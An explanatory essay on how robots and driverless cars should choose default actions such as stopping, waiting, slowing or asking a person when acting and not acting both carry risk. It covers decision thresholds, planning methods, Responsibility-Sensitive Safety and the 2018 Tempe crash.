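# Choosing default actions for robots when both acting and waiting carry risk

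## Why stopping is not always the safe choice

A default action is what a robot does when it cannot resolve a situation before it must respond. Its designers choose the action in advance, usually from a few options: stop, carry on, slow down, retreat, or ask a person. The choice was easy for most industrial machines, because they were no longer dangerous once they stopped moving. It is harder for robots that drive on public roads, lift patients or patrol buildings, because any of these defaults, including stopping, can injure someone.

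Three invented cases give an idea of the problem.

A driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway at dusk when its sensors detect a low, dark shape in its lane, 120 metres ahead. The shape could be a strip of tyre, a bin bag or a person. A lorry is following closely.

A care robot is lifting a woman out of bed and into a wheelchair. Halfway through, with all her weight on its arms, she cries out and twists. She may be in pain or only startled. She may also have begun to slip, in which case the robot has about two seconds to act.

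A security robot on its night round of an office car park finds a man crouching by a car, one hand on the door. He does not answer its recorded greeting. He might be a thief, or he might be having a stroke and unable to speak, in which case he needs an ambulance quickly.

The *deadline* of an action is the last moment at which it can still prevent the harm. Different actions have different deadlines. A car braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 28 metres a second. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², stops it in 55 metres, so its sensors have a little over two seconds to make out the shape before it is too late to brake hard. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 129 metres, and the deadline for that had passed before the shape came into view. A question to a human operator also has a deadline, because the answer must arrive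 while a useful action is still possible.

If the car carries on and the shape is a person, that is a *miss*, a failure to respond to a real hazard. If the car brakes hard for a bin bag, that is a *false alarm*, a response to a hazard that is not there. A false alarm may be dangerous when a lorry is close behind. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, who developed an emergency stopping system for automated vehicles, count rear-end collisions and loss of traction among the risks of full braking.

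Making any given detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, although better sensors ease this trade-off. In *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, Koopman and Wagner, two engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, considered software that detects pedestrians on cluttered city streets. They thought it would be exceedingly difficult to limit serious misses, such as overlooking a child in a crosswalk, to one every ten million hours without causing an unacceptable number of stops at empty crosswalks.

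Decision theory has a formula for weighing two errors, stopping needlessly and continuing when the robot should stop, by how likely and how bad each one is. If stopping had no downside, a robot could stop whenever it was in doubt, without using the formula. For some machines, stopping has almost no downside.

### Machines with a safe stopped state, and machines without one

A *safe state* is one whose risk is below a threshold that somebody has accepted. For a lathe, it is the spindle at rest. When the operator opens the guard, a switch cuts the motor, and the spindle, which could have taken off a finger, stops seconds later.

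Railways made it a principle to stop when equipment fails. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces fail-safe design to the electromechanical signalling of the late nineteenth century, in which a broken wire or a failed relay made the signal show "stop". Train brakes work in a similar way. Full air pressure keeps them released, and a loss of pressure applies them. The equipment goes into its safe state when it loses power, so nobody has to make a decision in the moment. However, the stopped train is safe because signals keep the next train out of the section of track where it is standing.

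Koopman and Wagner describe the general strategy behind most transport systems as "fail-stop", in which redundant computers check each other's work and shut the system down when something is wrong. In their view, this works well for trains and elevators. Railways also have backup computers, but these keep the service running and are not needed for safety.

An aircraft in flight has to keep working long enough to land at a diversion airport. Individual parts may shut down as long as the aircraft as a whole keeps working, which is one reason an airliner has at least two engines. Although the nuclear power and aviation industries otherwise think about safety in similar ways, *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) points out that a nuclear power plant can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, while an aircraft cannot always do so.

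Cars fall in between. Koopman and Wagner regard a stalled engine as safe much of the time, but not, for example, when a car is accelerating onto a highway with no shoulder. They were also describing an industry that assumed a human driver could take over whenever the automation failed, an assumption that doesn't hold for a car with nobody at the wheel.

The lathe, the train and the aircraft differ in what they need to stay safe after a stop. The aircraft needs power and control. The train does not, but other traffic must keep away from it. A car stopped on a fast road has the same need, but no signalling system to meet it. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of current driverless cars, arguing that stopping in response to uncertainty assumes that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary vehicle. They collect public reports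 of cases where the surroundings did not adapt, including one from Austin, Texas, in 2026, in which a driverless car obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. These reports, drawn from news stories and official hearings, establish that such stops happen, but not how often, or how many collisions other stops prevented.

The car is nearly as safe to stop as the lathe when it is crawling through an empty car park, but much less so in the middle lane of a motorway. The care robot is as safe to stop as the lathe when its arms are empty. Halfway through a lift it is more like the aircraft, because the woman is in the air and the safe states are at either end of the movement, on the bed or in the chair. If the robot freezes, its motors or brakes must keep holding her, and if she is slipping, holding still does not help her.

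Unlike the other robots, the security robot can stand still all night without hurting anybody. But the danger in the car park does not come from the robot, so stopping the robot does not remove the danger. If the man is having a stroke, a robot that stops and does nothing more does not help him.

So whether a stopped state is safe depends on the machine, the moment and the place. Some definitions do not allow for this. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), which compares how engineers use these terms, cites one definition of the safe state as a "condition where the vehicle and occupants are safe", which leaves out other road users, such as the lorry driver behind. Another definition in the survey usefully adds that a fail-safe system must maintain the safe state after reaching it, and leave it only after a further step such as an external reset.

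### Who has to respond

The car industry has the most developed vocabulary for dividing responsibility between people and machines. Most of it comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a person supervising. Its *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for, such as a motorway in dry weather or a single city centre. *Fallback* is how a person or the ADS responds when the ADS fails or leaves its ODD.

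SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives or supervises the whole time. From level 3 up, the automated driving system (ADS) drives. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in who performs the fallback when the ADS can't continue driving.

At level 3, the fallback is a person in the driver's seat, who need not watch the road but must be ready to take over on a *transition demand* (SAE calls this a "request to intervene"). The automated driving system can keep driving for at least several seconds after making the demand. If nobody responds, a separate function of the vehicle may brake it to a stop in its lane. Some level 3 systems can also pull over unaided when there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot do so in every situation that calls for it.

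At level 4, nobody in the car has to respond. The ADS itself must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, roughly a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Level 5 works the same way, without the limits of an ODD.

None of this helps with the shape on the motorway. A handover takes several seconds, and the car has only a little over two seconds in which to brake hard. In any case, SAE counts responding to objects on the road, even urgently, as part of normal driving, which is the ADS's job at both levels. The levels define who takes over when the ADS can no longer drive, but not what the ADS should do about an object it cannot identify.

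The manufacturer assigns a car's SAE automation level based on what it intends the system to do, and no test can measure that level. Under SAE's rules, a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a level 3 car is still expected to take over.

### Faults, unforeseen conditions and ambiguity

A robot can need its default action for three quite different reasons, and they do not all call for the same one.

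Part of the robot may have broken, leaving it able to do less than before. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-looking sensors, includes light detectors that lose sensitivity and firmware that crashes. Engineers can catch many faults well by running the same calculation on two computers, because the results will differ when one of them fails.

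A system can also fail when every part works, if it meets conditions that its designers did not provide for. Leveson retells a case from an American Air Force manual about a missile silo with an elevator. The designers had sized the counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it. They had not considered that after an exercise the crew would have to lower the missile still full of fuel, so the specification omitted this. The drive mechanism held the missile for all but the last five feet. Then the missile dropped, and the explosion turned a silo 40 feet across into a hole about 100 feet across.

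The last possibility is ambiguity, where everything works and conditions are ordinary, but the robot still cannot tell what is in front of it. In an example from SAE International, a level 4 vehicle stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to drive over it. The motorway car, the care robot and the security robot all face this kind of ambiguity. Cross-checking does little to help them, because a second working computer given the same blurred image will have the same problem. But since nothing has failed, the robot can still slow down, change lane or look from another angle, which a robot with a dead sensor might not be able to do. An immediate stop can therefore be a poor response to ambiguity even when it is the right response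 to a sensor failure.

Safety engineering developed mainly around faults. Leveson notes that commercial aviation and nuclear power both concentrate on component failure as the cause of accidents, although serious accidents have happened with every component working as specified. The central car safety standard, ISO 26262, likewise covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), partly fills this gap. It covers vehicles that are hazardous even without a fault, because they perceive their surroundings badly or make decisions that people do not expect.

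The newer standard also defines fallback more broadly. SAE ties fallback to a failure or an exit from the ODD, so under its wording the car that stopped for an empty bag was in normal operation throughout. ISO (2022) adds two triggers: detecting that the system's specification or performance is insufficient, and detecting that its behaviour is potentially hazardous.

Machinery law still relies on the older idea that stopping is safe. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation (text on EUR-Lex), a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected validation signal does not arrive in time. None of these conditions covers uncertainty about what is in front of the machine. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation gives a remote supervisor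 one option besides stopping and starting, which is to move the machine to a safe position and a safe state. This option implies that the place where a machine stops may not be safe.

A real event can involve more than one of the three sources. A cracked lens is a fault, but the moisture that condenses behind it comes from the weather. The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is a larger example. It knocked out traffic lights across about a third of the city, and Nusca (2025) reported in *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over, blocking intersections. Waymo suspended the service until the following evening.

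Nothing in the published accounts points to a fault in the cars. Waymo said that its cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would occasionally request that a person confirm its choice, and with so many lights out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith accepts that a car has level 4 automation if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it instead pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

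## Calculating whether to act, wait or ask

In the simplest case, a robot can either act (by braking, say) or carry on, and the hazard it suspects is either real or not. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Let M be how much worse it is to carry on than to act when the hazard is real (a miss), and F how much worse it is to act than to carry on when it is not (a false alarm). M and F can be in any unit that covers both, such as expected injuries.

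Carrying on has an expected cost of pM, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. With a 1% threshold, a car should brake even when it estimates a 98% chance that the shape in its lane is a bin bag.

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the medical rule as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With M for B and F for H, it is the same formula. They add that clinicians have not used it widely because its thresholds look implausibly different from the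 ones doctors act on. Either the doctors are wrong or the benefits and harms entered into the formula leave something out, and the same doubt applies to any threshold used in a robot.

M also changes with time. Once it is too late to stop, the car hits the shape whether it brakes or not, and M shrinks to the difference between a fast impact and a slower one.

### Waiting for a better view

A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a stopping distance of v·t + v²/2a, where v·t is the distance it travels during its own delay t before the brakes take effect. At 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is 6.7 + 12.8, or about 19.5 metres.

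Suppose this car is on a city street when a dark shape appears in its lane 60 metres ahead and stays there. The car can travel about 40 metres more, which takes three seconds, before it must brake hard. The other inputs are illustrative. A needless hard stop has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 99, and the car estimates a 3% chance that the shape is a person. Each second at full speed towards the shape adds 0.1 to the expected loss because the car has less room to react to any other surprise.

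Carrying on has an expected loss of 0.03 × 99, or 2.97. Braking hard at once has an expected loss of 0.97 × 1, or 0.97. If each further second of looking has a 30% chance of identifying the shape, then looking for one second and braking hard if still in doubt has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.97, or about 0.78. Looking until the deadline lowers the expected loss to about 0.55, but one second later the car can no longer stop in time.

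Taking another look is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this principle to medicine, using two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and consider testing only between them. With the inputs above, the car's thresholds are about 0.3% and 67%. The car should brake without taking another look if it is more than 67% sure that the shape is a person.

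The car also loses the option of braking gently if it looks for more than 0.6 seconds, because stopping at 2 m/s² takes about 52 metres.

*OnCue* (2026) generates simulated scenes with hidden road users. In its tests, lengthening the response window from one second to three cut one planner's collision rate with cyclists from 59.1% to 5.5%. But in 29 cyclist situations, another planner avoided a collision with the one-second window and crashed with the three-second one, possibly because it passed ahead of the cyclist when the window was short. A test of the driving software Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) suggests that slowing early helps. When another vehicle turned left across its path, Autoware avoided a collision only in runs where it was already slowing as the turn began.

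### Asking a person

Let q be the probability that a person's answer arrives before the deadline. If G is the expected cost after a good answer, D the expected cost of the default that the robot falls back on without one, and R the risk it runs while waiting, then the cost of asking is:

qG + (1 − q)D + R

The city car covers 67 metres in five seconds. If it holds its speed while asking a remote operator about the shape, and the answer takes five seconds, the car will already have driven over it. The answer is useful only if it comes within three seconds. Suppose only one answer in ten arrives in time, such an answer leaves no further loss, and the car brakes hard at the deadline if it has no answer. The expected loss from asking is then 0.9 × 0.97, plus 0.3 for three seconds at full speed, or 1.17. Braking hard at once is better, with an expected loss of 0.97.

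The result changes if the car brakes gently while it waits. After five seconds it has slowed to 4.4 m/s and is still 13 metres from the shape. If no answer comes, it stops after about seven seconds, 8 metres short of the shape. If eight answers in ten arrive in time, slowing carries a penalty of 0.2, and stopping in the lane for no reason adds another 0.3, then the expected penalty for asking is 0.2 × 0.97 × 0.3 + 0.2, or about 0.26.

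| What the car does | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| Carries on | 2.97 |
| Asks at full speed, brakes hard after 3 seconds without an answer | 1.17 |
| Brakes hard at once | 0.97 |
| Looks for up to 3 seconds, then brakes hard if still unsure | 0.55 |
| Brakes gently to a stop without asking | 0.49 |
| Asks while braking gently | 0.26 |

Different inputs would reorder the table, and q in particular has to come from measurements of how fast drivers and operators respond. Whatever the inputs, a moving car has to do something while it waits for an answer, so a robot that asks a person still needs default actions. It needs one for the wait, which affects how long the person has to respond, and one for when no answer comes.

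*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group in California and had to decide when to consult their users. An early version waited indefinitely for a user's answer, while the other people at the meeting sat in a room with no word from their missing colleague. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the software decided for itself, but this also led to mistakes. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

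Their remedy was to plan the whole sequence in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. For each moment at which an answer might come, the model takes the expected quality of the decision, subtracts a penalty for waiting that never falls as the deadline approaches, and weights the result by the probability of an answer at that moment. A last term covers the case where no answer comes and the agent decides alone. This is the earlier formula for asking, with q spread out over time. The model also has an action that gains time but carries a penalty, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, which corresponds to gentle braking in the car example.

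### Planning under uncertainty

In reality the robot chooses again several times a second, and each choice affects what it will see next. The standard mathematical tool for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and a reward or penalty. Since the robot cannot see the true state, it keeps a *belief*, a probability for every state, and updates it with each reading. If the car's belief that an object is a person rather than a bag is 3%, and the next camera image is eight times as likely to come from a person as from a bag, the odds rise from 3:97 to 24:97, which is a belief of about 20%.

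In a POMDP, waiting and asking are actions like any other, so they need no separate formulas. Their value depends on the better decisions they make possible later. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that has to work out from imperfect sound whether an ambulance is coming, and from imperfect camera images what colour the light is.

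*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) gives the car only three choices (stop, yield and go), but computing the best one exactly is still generally intractable. Practical planners therefore simplify the problem. *HyPlan* (2025) covers road users hidden from view, but assumes that the sensors make no errors and that everyone walks or drives straight to their goal. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), built for real-time driving, compares nine manoeuvres of two seconds each and plans eight seconds ahead. The uncertainty it models is about where other road users intend to go. It also treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next action, so the planner assigns no value to slowing down only to get a better look, or to asking anyone. Both planners model what other road users will do, which is not much help in deciding whether a dark shape is a road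 user at all.

### When no action is left

A robot that waits too long can reach a state from which it will eventually collide with something, whatever it does next. Fraichard and Asama introduced this idea in *Inevitable collision states*. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall, when it is too late to stop or turn. The set of such states gets much larger as speed increases.

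Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, derived three conditions for avoiding states in which a collision is inevitable. The robot must consider its own dynamics, how the objects around it will move, and the whole future instead of the next few seconds. The second condition alone can greatly increase the distance a robot needs. A robot moving at speed v that can brake at rate a needs v²/2a to stop. If an object is coming towards it at speed u and will not stop, the robot has to brake and then reverse, and the distance grows to (v + u)²/2a. For a robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s², an object approaching at 1 m/s raises the distance from 2 metres to 4.5.

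Fraichard then checked the methods behind several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. Every method broke at least one condition. Fraichard conjectured that the people had done all the avoiding, and that the robots might have hit blind visitors. If so, a good safety record among people who avoid the robot is weak evidence that its own default actions are safe.

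No vehicle on a public road can meet the conditions completely. According to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), even perfect sensing would not guarantee safety there, because other road users can always move unpredictably. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into the path of a simulated car. When the object appeared half a second ahead, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22% of the cases in one data set and 28% in the other. At the longer look-ahead times tested, every collision was avoidable.

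Researchers have responded by weakening the goal. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* aims for "passive motion safety", which guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. That is a sensible aim for a museum guide robot, but it permits the accident that a car can cause by stopping in the middle lane of a motorway. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the strict goal is also unworkable in crowds, because it rules out so many states that the robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision in each state and let the robot proceed when it is low enough. That brings back the threshold and the question of what p is.

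### Keeping an emergency trajectory ready

Another approach is to ensure that the robot always has a way out. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, do this with software that checks every plan before the car may follow it. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do. The checking software then computes everywhere they could legally go and finds the last point on the path from which the car could still avoid all those areas. From that point, it computes an emergency trajectory, by braking or swerving, to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

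If this check succeeds, the car may drive the first stretch of its path while the software checks the next one. If a check fails, the car follows the emergency trajectory it already has. It always has one because it starts from a standstill, which counts as safe, and moves only when it has a verified emergency trajectory. The software therefore continually recomputes the default action, which may be a swerve rather than a stop. In one test, another car cut in and braked, and the deadline for swerving fell one time step later than for braking.

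Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW, some using a planner designed to ignore obstacles, and the car had no collisions. They also ran the software on recordings of a person driving through and around Munich in commuter traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, verification succeeded in 98.36% of 6,157 checks. About half of the 101 failures were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The rest, 0.87% of all checks, were false alarms, most of which arose because the software had no right-of-way rules. The longest false alarm would have slowed the car by 30%. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a single drive of around 23 minutes, and because a person was driving, the car never carried out the interventions and nobody experienced their effects.

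The proof assumes that other road users obey the law and that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The second assumption excludes the problem of the dark shape, which may or may not be an obstacle. The method covers every legal action by other road users, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely each one is, but a separate step must first classify the shape. If that step classifies every shape as an obstacle, the car will also brake for harmless objects such as bags.

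*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) extends the approach to people who may be hidden, for example behind parked cars. The car follows a "hopeful" plan only while it has a safe fallback against everyone who could emerge. Here too, the guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state and its predictions include every place someone could reach. The guarantee doesn't settle whether the car should reach the safe state quickly or comfortably, a question raised in an earlier paper on hidden road users, *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018). If the car is limited to comfortable emergency manoeuvres, it will have to switch to them more often.

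### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses simpler geometry and assumes more about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the legal duty to take reasonable care. They reject absolute safety as a goal because a car with others on all sides cannot guarantee it, and a rule against being in that position would keep cars off the road.

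The core of RSS is a safe following distance. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably could, at b_max. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, may even accelerate at up to a_acc during that time, and then brakes at no less than b_min. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the distance is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

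or zero if the result is negative. Take two cars at 13.4 m/s and, as illustrative values, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front. The safe distance is then about 21.6 metres. When the gap falls below it, the rear car has to make the "proper response", which is to brake at b_min or harder, once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Similar rules apply sideways. If everyone follows them, there are no collisions, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this for cars in line.

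How cautious RSS is depends entirely on its parameters. If the rear car assumes that the one in front could stop instantly, the last term disappears and the distance in the example grows to 32.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to settle the values. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues against fixed values because grip and braking vary so much with conditions that values chosen at design time end up either unsafe or too cautious. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) assumes a much worse case than RSS does, and computes how soon a collision could happen if the other party were chasing the robot at full acceleration.

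Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers behave sensibly, but their own guarantee also depends on other drivers, who must obey the law. In effect, both approaches guarantee that the car won't be to blame for an accident. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call their guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others keep to the traffic rules.

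Neither method protects the car from behind. When Pek and Althoff's car plans an emergency stop in its own lane, the calculation leaves out the vehicles following it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. RSS likewise puts the duty on the rear driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if the front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same moment. Both methods therefore give no weight to the harm a false alarm could do to the driver of the lorry behind the motorway car, though that may be fair to the car's owner.

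### Unknown probabilities and unequal costs

The threshold formula requires a value for p, which may be unknown. The braking errors that researchers have measured in real vehicles are a better guide than a detector's confidence score, which is not automatically a probability. Sometimes a rough range is enough. With a threshold of 1%, a car should still act if p can only be placed between 2% and 60%. If the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the formula cannot settle the choice, and the designers need another principle, such as preferring the option with the least bad worst case. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, presented 1,638 people with such situations, some with known probabilities and some without, and report a preference for defaults in their moral judgements. This finding concerns what people accept and does not show whether the default they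 prefer is safer.

The formula adds up harms as if they all fell on one person. That is often true in medicine, so Djulbegovic and colleagues can let the patient decide how heavily to weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If a patient minds the side effects twice as much, the threshold doubles. On the motorway, a miss harms the person lying in the road, while a false alarm harms the lorry driver and the car's own passengers. These people would choose different weights, and the car can't ask any of them, so whoever sets F and M decides how much risk to move from one group to another.

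Irreversible harm complicates the calculation, because a death is permanent while a blocked lane eventually clears. If designers treat death as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and the robot must stop even for a shadow. A more workable approach is to favour actions that the robot can reverse. The car can release the brakes a second after applying them gently, but it can't undo a collision, so slowing early makes sense even when p is low. This approach stops working when both errors can kill. If the lorry could hit the car at speed, slowing may also cause irreversible harm, and the designers must again compare probabilities.

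### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

So far a false alarm and a miss have differed only in how bad they are. Many people also think it is worse to injure someone by acting than by failing to act. A designer who agrees could multiply F by a weight w, so that the threshold becomes wF/(wF + M). In the city example, a weight of 10 raises the threshold from 1% to about 9%, so the car that was 3% sure of a person should now drive on instead of braking.

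Philosophers have argued for decades about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, hold that it is not, and almost all of their opponents disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if consequentialists are right, there would be no moral objection to bombing innocent civilians whenever it reduced the total deaths in a war, and there should be an outcry at the failure to save children from malnutrition and measles. People who find the first implication intolerable have a reason to keep the distinction, though the second may give others a reason to doubt it. One defence of the distinction is that a person's body is their own, so nobody may injure it merely to reduce the total harm. Critics answer that this supports some limit on trading people off against each other, but does not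 show that the limit belongs between doing and allowing harm.

The critics have an extra argument when the agent is a robot. A driver who freezes may not have chosen anything, but a robot that carries on is following a default that engineers picked in advance, knowing the alternatives, so its omission is as deliberate as an act. A defender can reply that the moral difference between acting and omitting never depended on deliberateness. A hospital can also adopt a policy in advance, and a policy of killing one patient to save others still seems worse than a policy of letting some die.

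For the car, the harder problem is deciding which option is the omission. If it fails to brake and runs someone over, its own moving mass causes the injury, so it would be odd to say that the car merely allowed it. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites work by Hanna on nearby cases, in which someone allows themselves to have done harm. Hanna argues that the promising ways of showing that this is not merely allowing harm seem to make it equivalent to doing harm, and vice versa. If running someone over counts as doing harm, the weight applies to both M and F and cancels out, so the threshold returns to 1%. The security robot's case is clearer. If it rolls past a man having a stroke, it has allowed a harm it did nothing to cause, so the weight would matter.

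One of the five basic rules of RSS, presented without argument, is that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. A car that fails to do this is therefore at fault, even if somebody else made the original mistake. But the car may swerve only if it keeps a safe distance from everyone else. It will not swerve into one cyclist to avoid hitting three pedestrians, even if swerving would do less total harm.

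## How sure a vehicle must be before it brakes

Emergency braking is the best-documented case of the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Investigators have reconstructed a fatal crash in which a car failed to brake, and regulators have received thousands of complaints about cars that braked for no reason.

*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies an ordinary car's brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. In a driverless car, the automated driving system (ADS) does this. In both cases, sensors detect an object and software classifies it, for example as a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The software then predicts the object's path, partly from its class, since a pedestrian, for example, may step off the kerb. If the risk of a collision exceeds a threshold, the software commands the brakes, which take a moment to build up force.

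A designer can reduce false alarms by making the software ignore faint sensor readings, wait until two kinds of sensor agree, or require more confidence about what the object is and where it is going. The software can also limit how hard the car brakes. All of these measures also delay or weaken the response to a real hazard.

False alarms are hard to avoid because real hazards are rare. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless objects for every real hazard. If its software brakes for 99% of hazards and only one in 1,000 harmless objects, it will still brake unnecessarily about ten times for every time it brakes for a real hazard. A lower threshold for braking would make that ratio worse.

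One remedy is to brake only after several detections in a row. If the sensors update ten times a second, two extra readings take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) travels four metres. This works well against random errors, but much less well against a shadow that looks like an obstacle in every image.

Needless braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Suppose the motorway car and the lorry following it are both travelling at 100 km/h, and the lorry driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 5 m/s². If the car brakes to a standstill at 7 m/s², the lorry needs a gap of about 64 metres to avoid hitting it, but a two-second distance gives it only 56 metres. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², 9 metres is enough.

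### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

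| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
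| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to classify her correctly and predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road. It also assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently tracked and classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

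At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do.

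Uber called this one-second delay "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it had introduced it because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the second had passed, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. A car that needs to brake harder than its limit to avoid someone will need to brake even harder a second later, unless the person has moved out of the way. The design therefore left little chance of hard braking in a real emergency. It also did not account for the benefit of a slower impact, which a pedestrian is more likely to survive.

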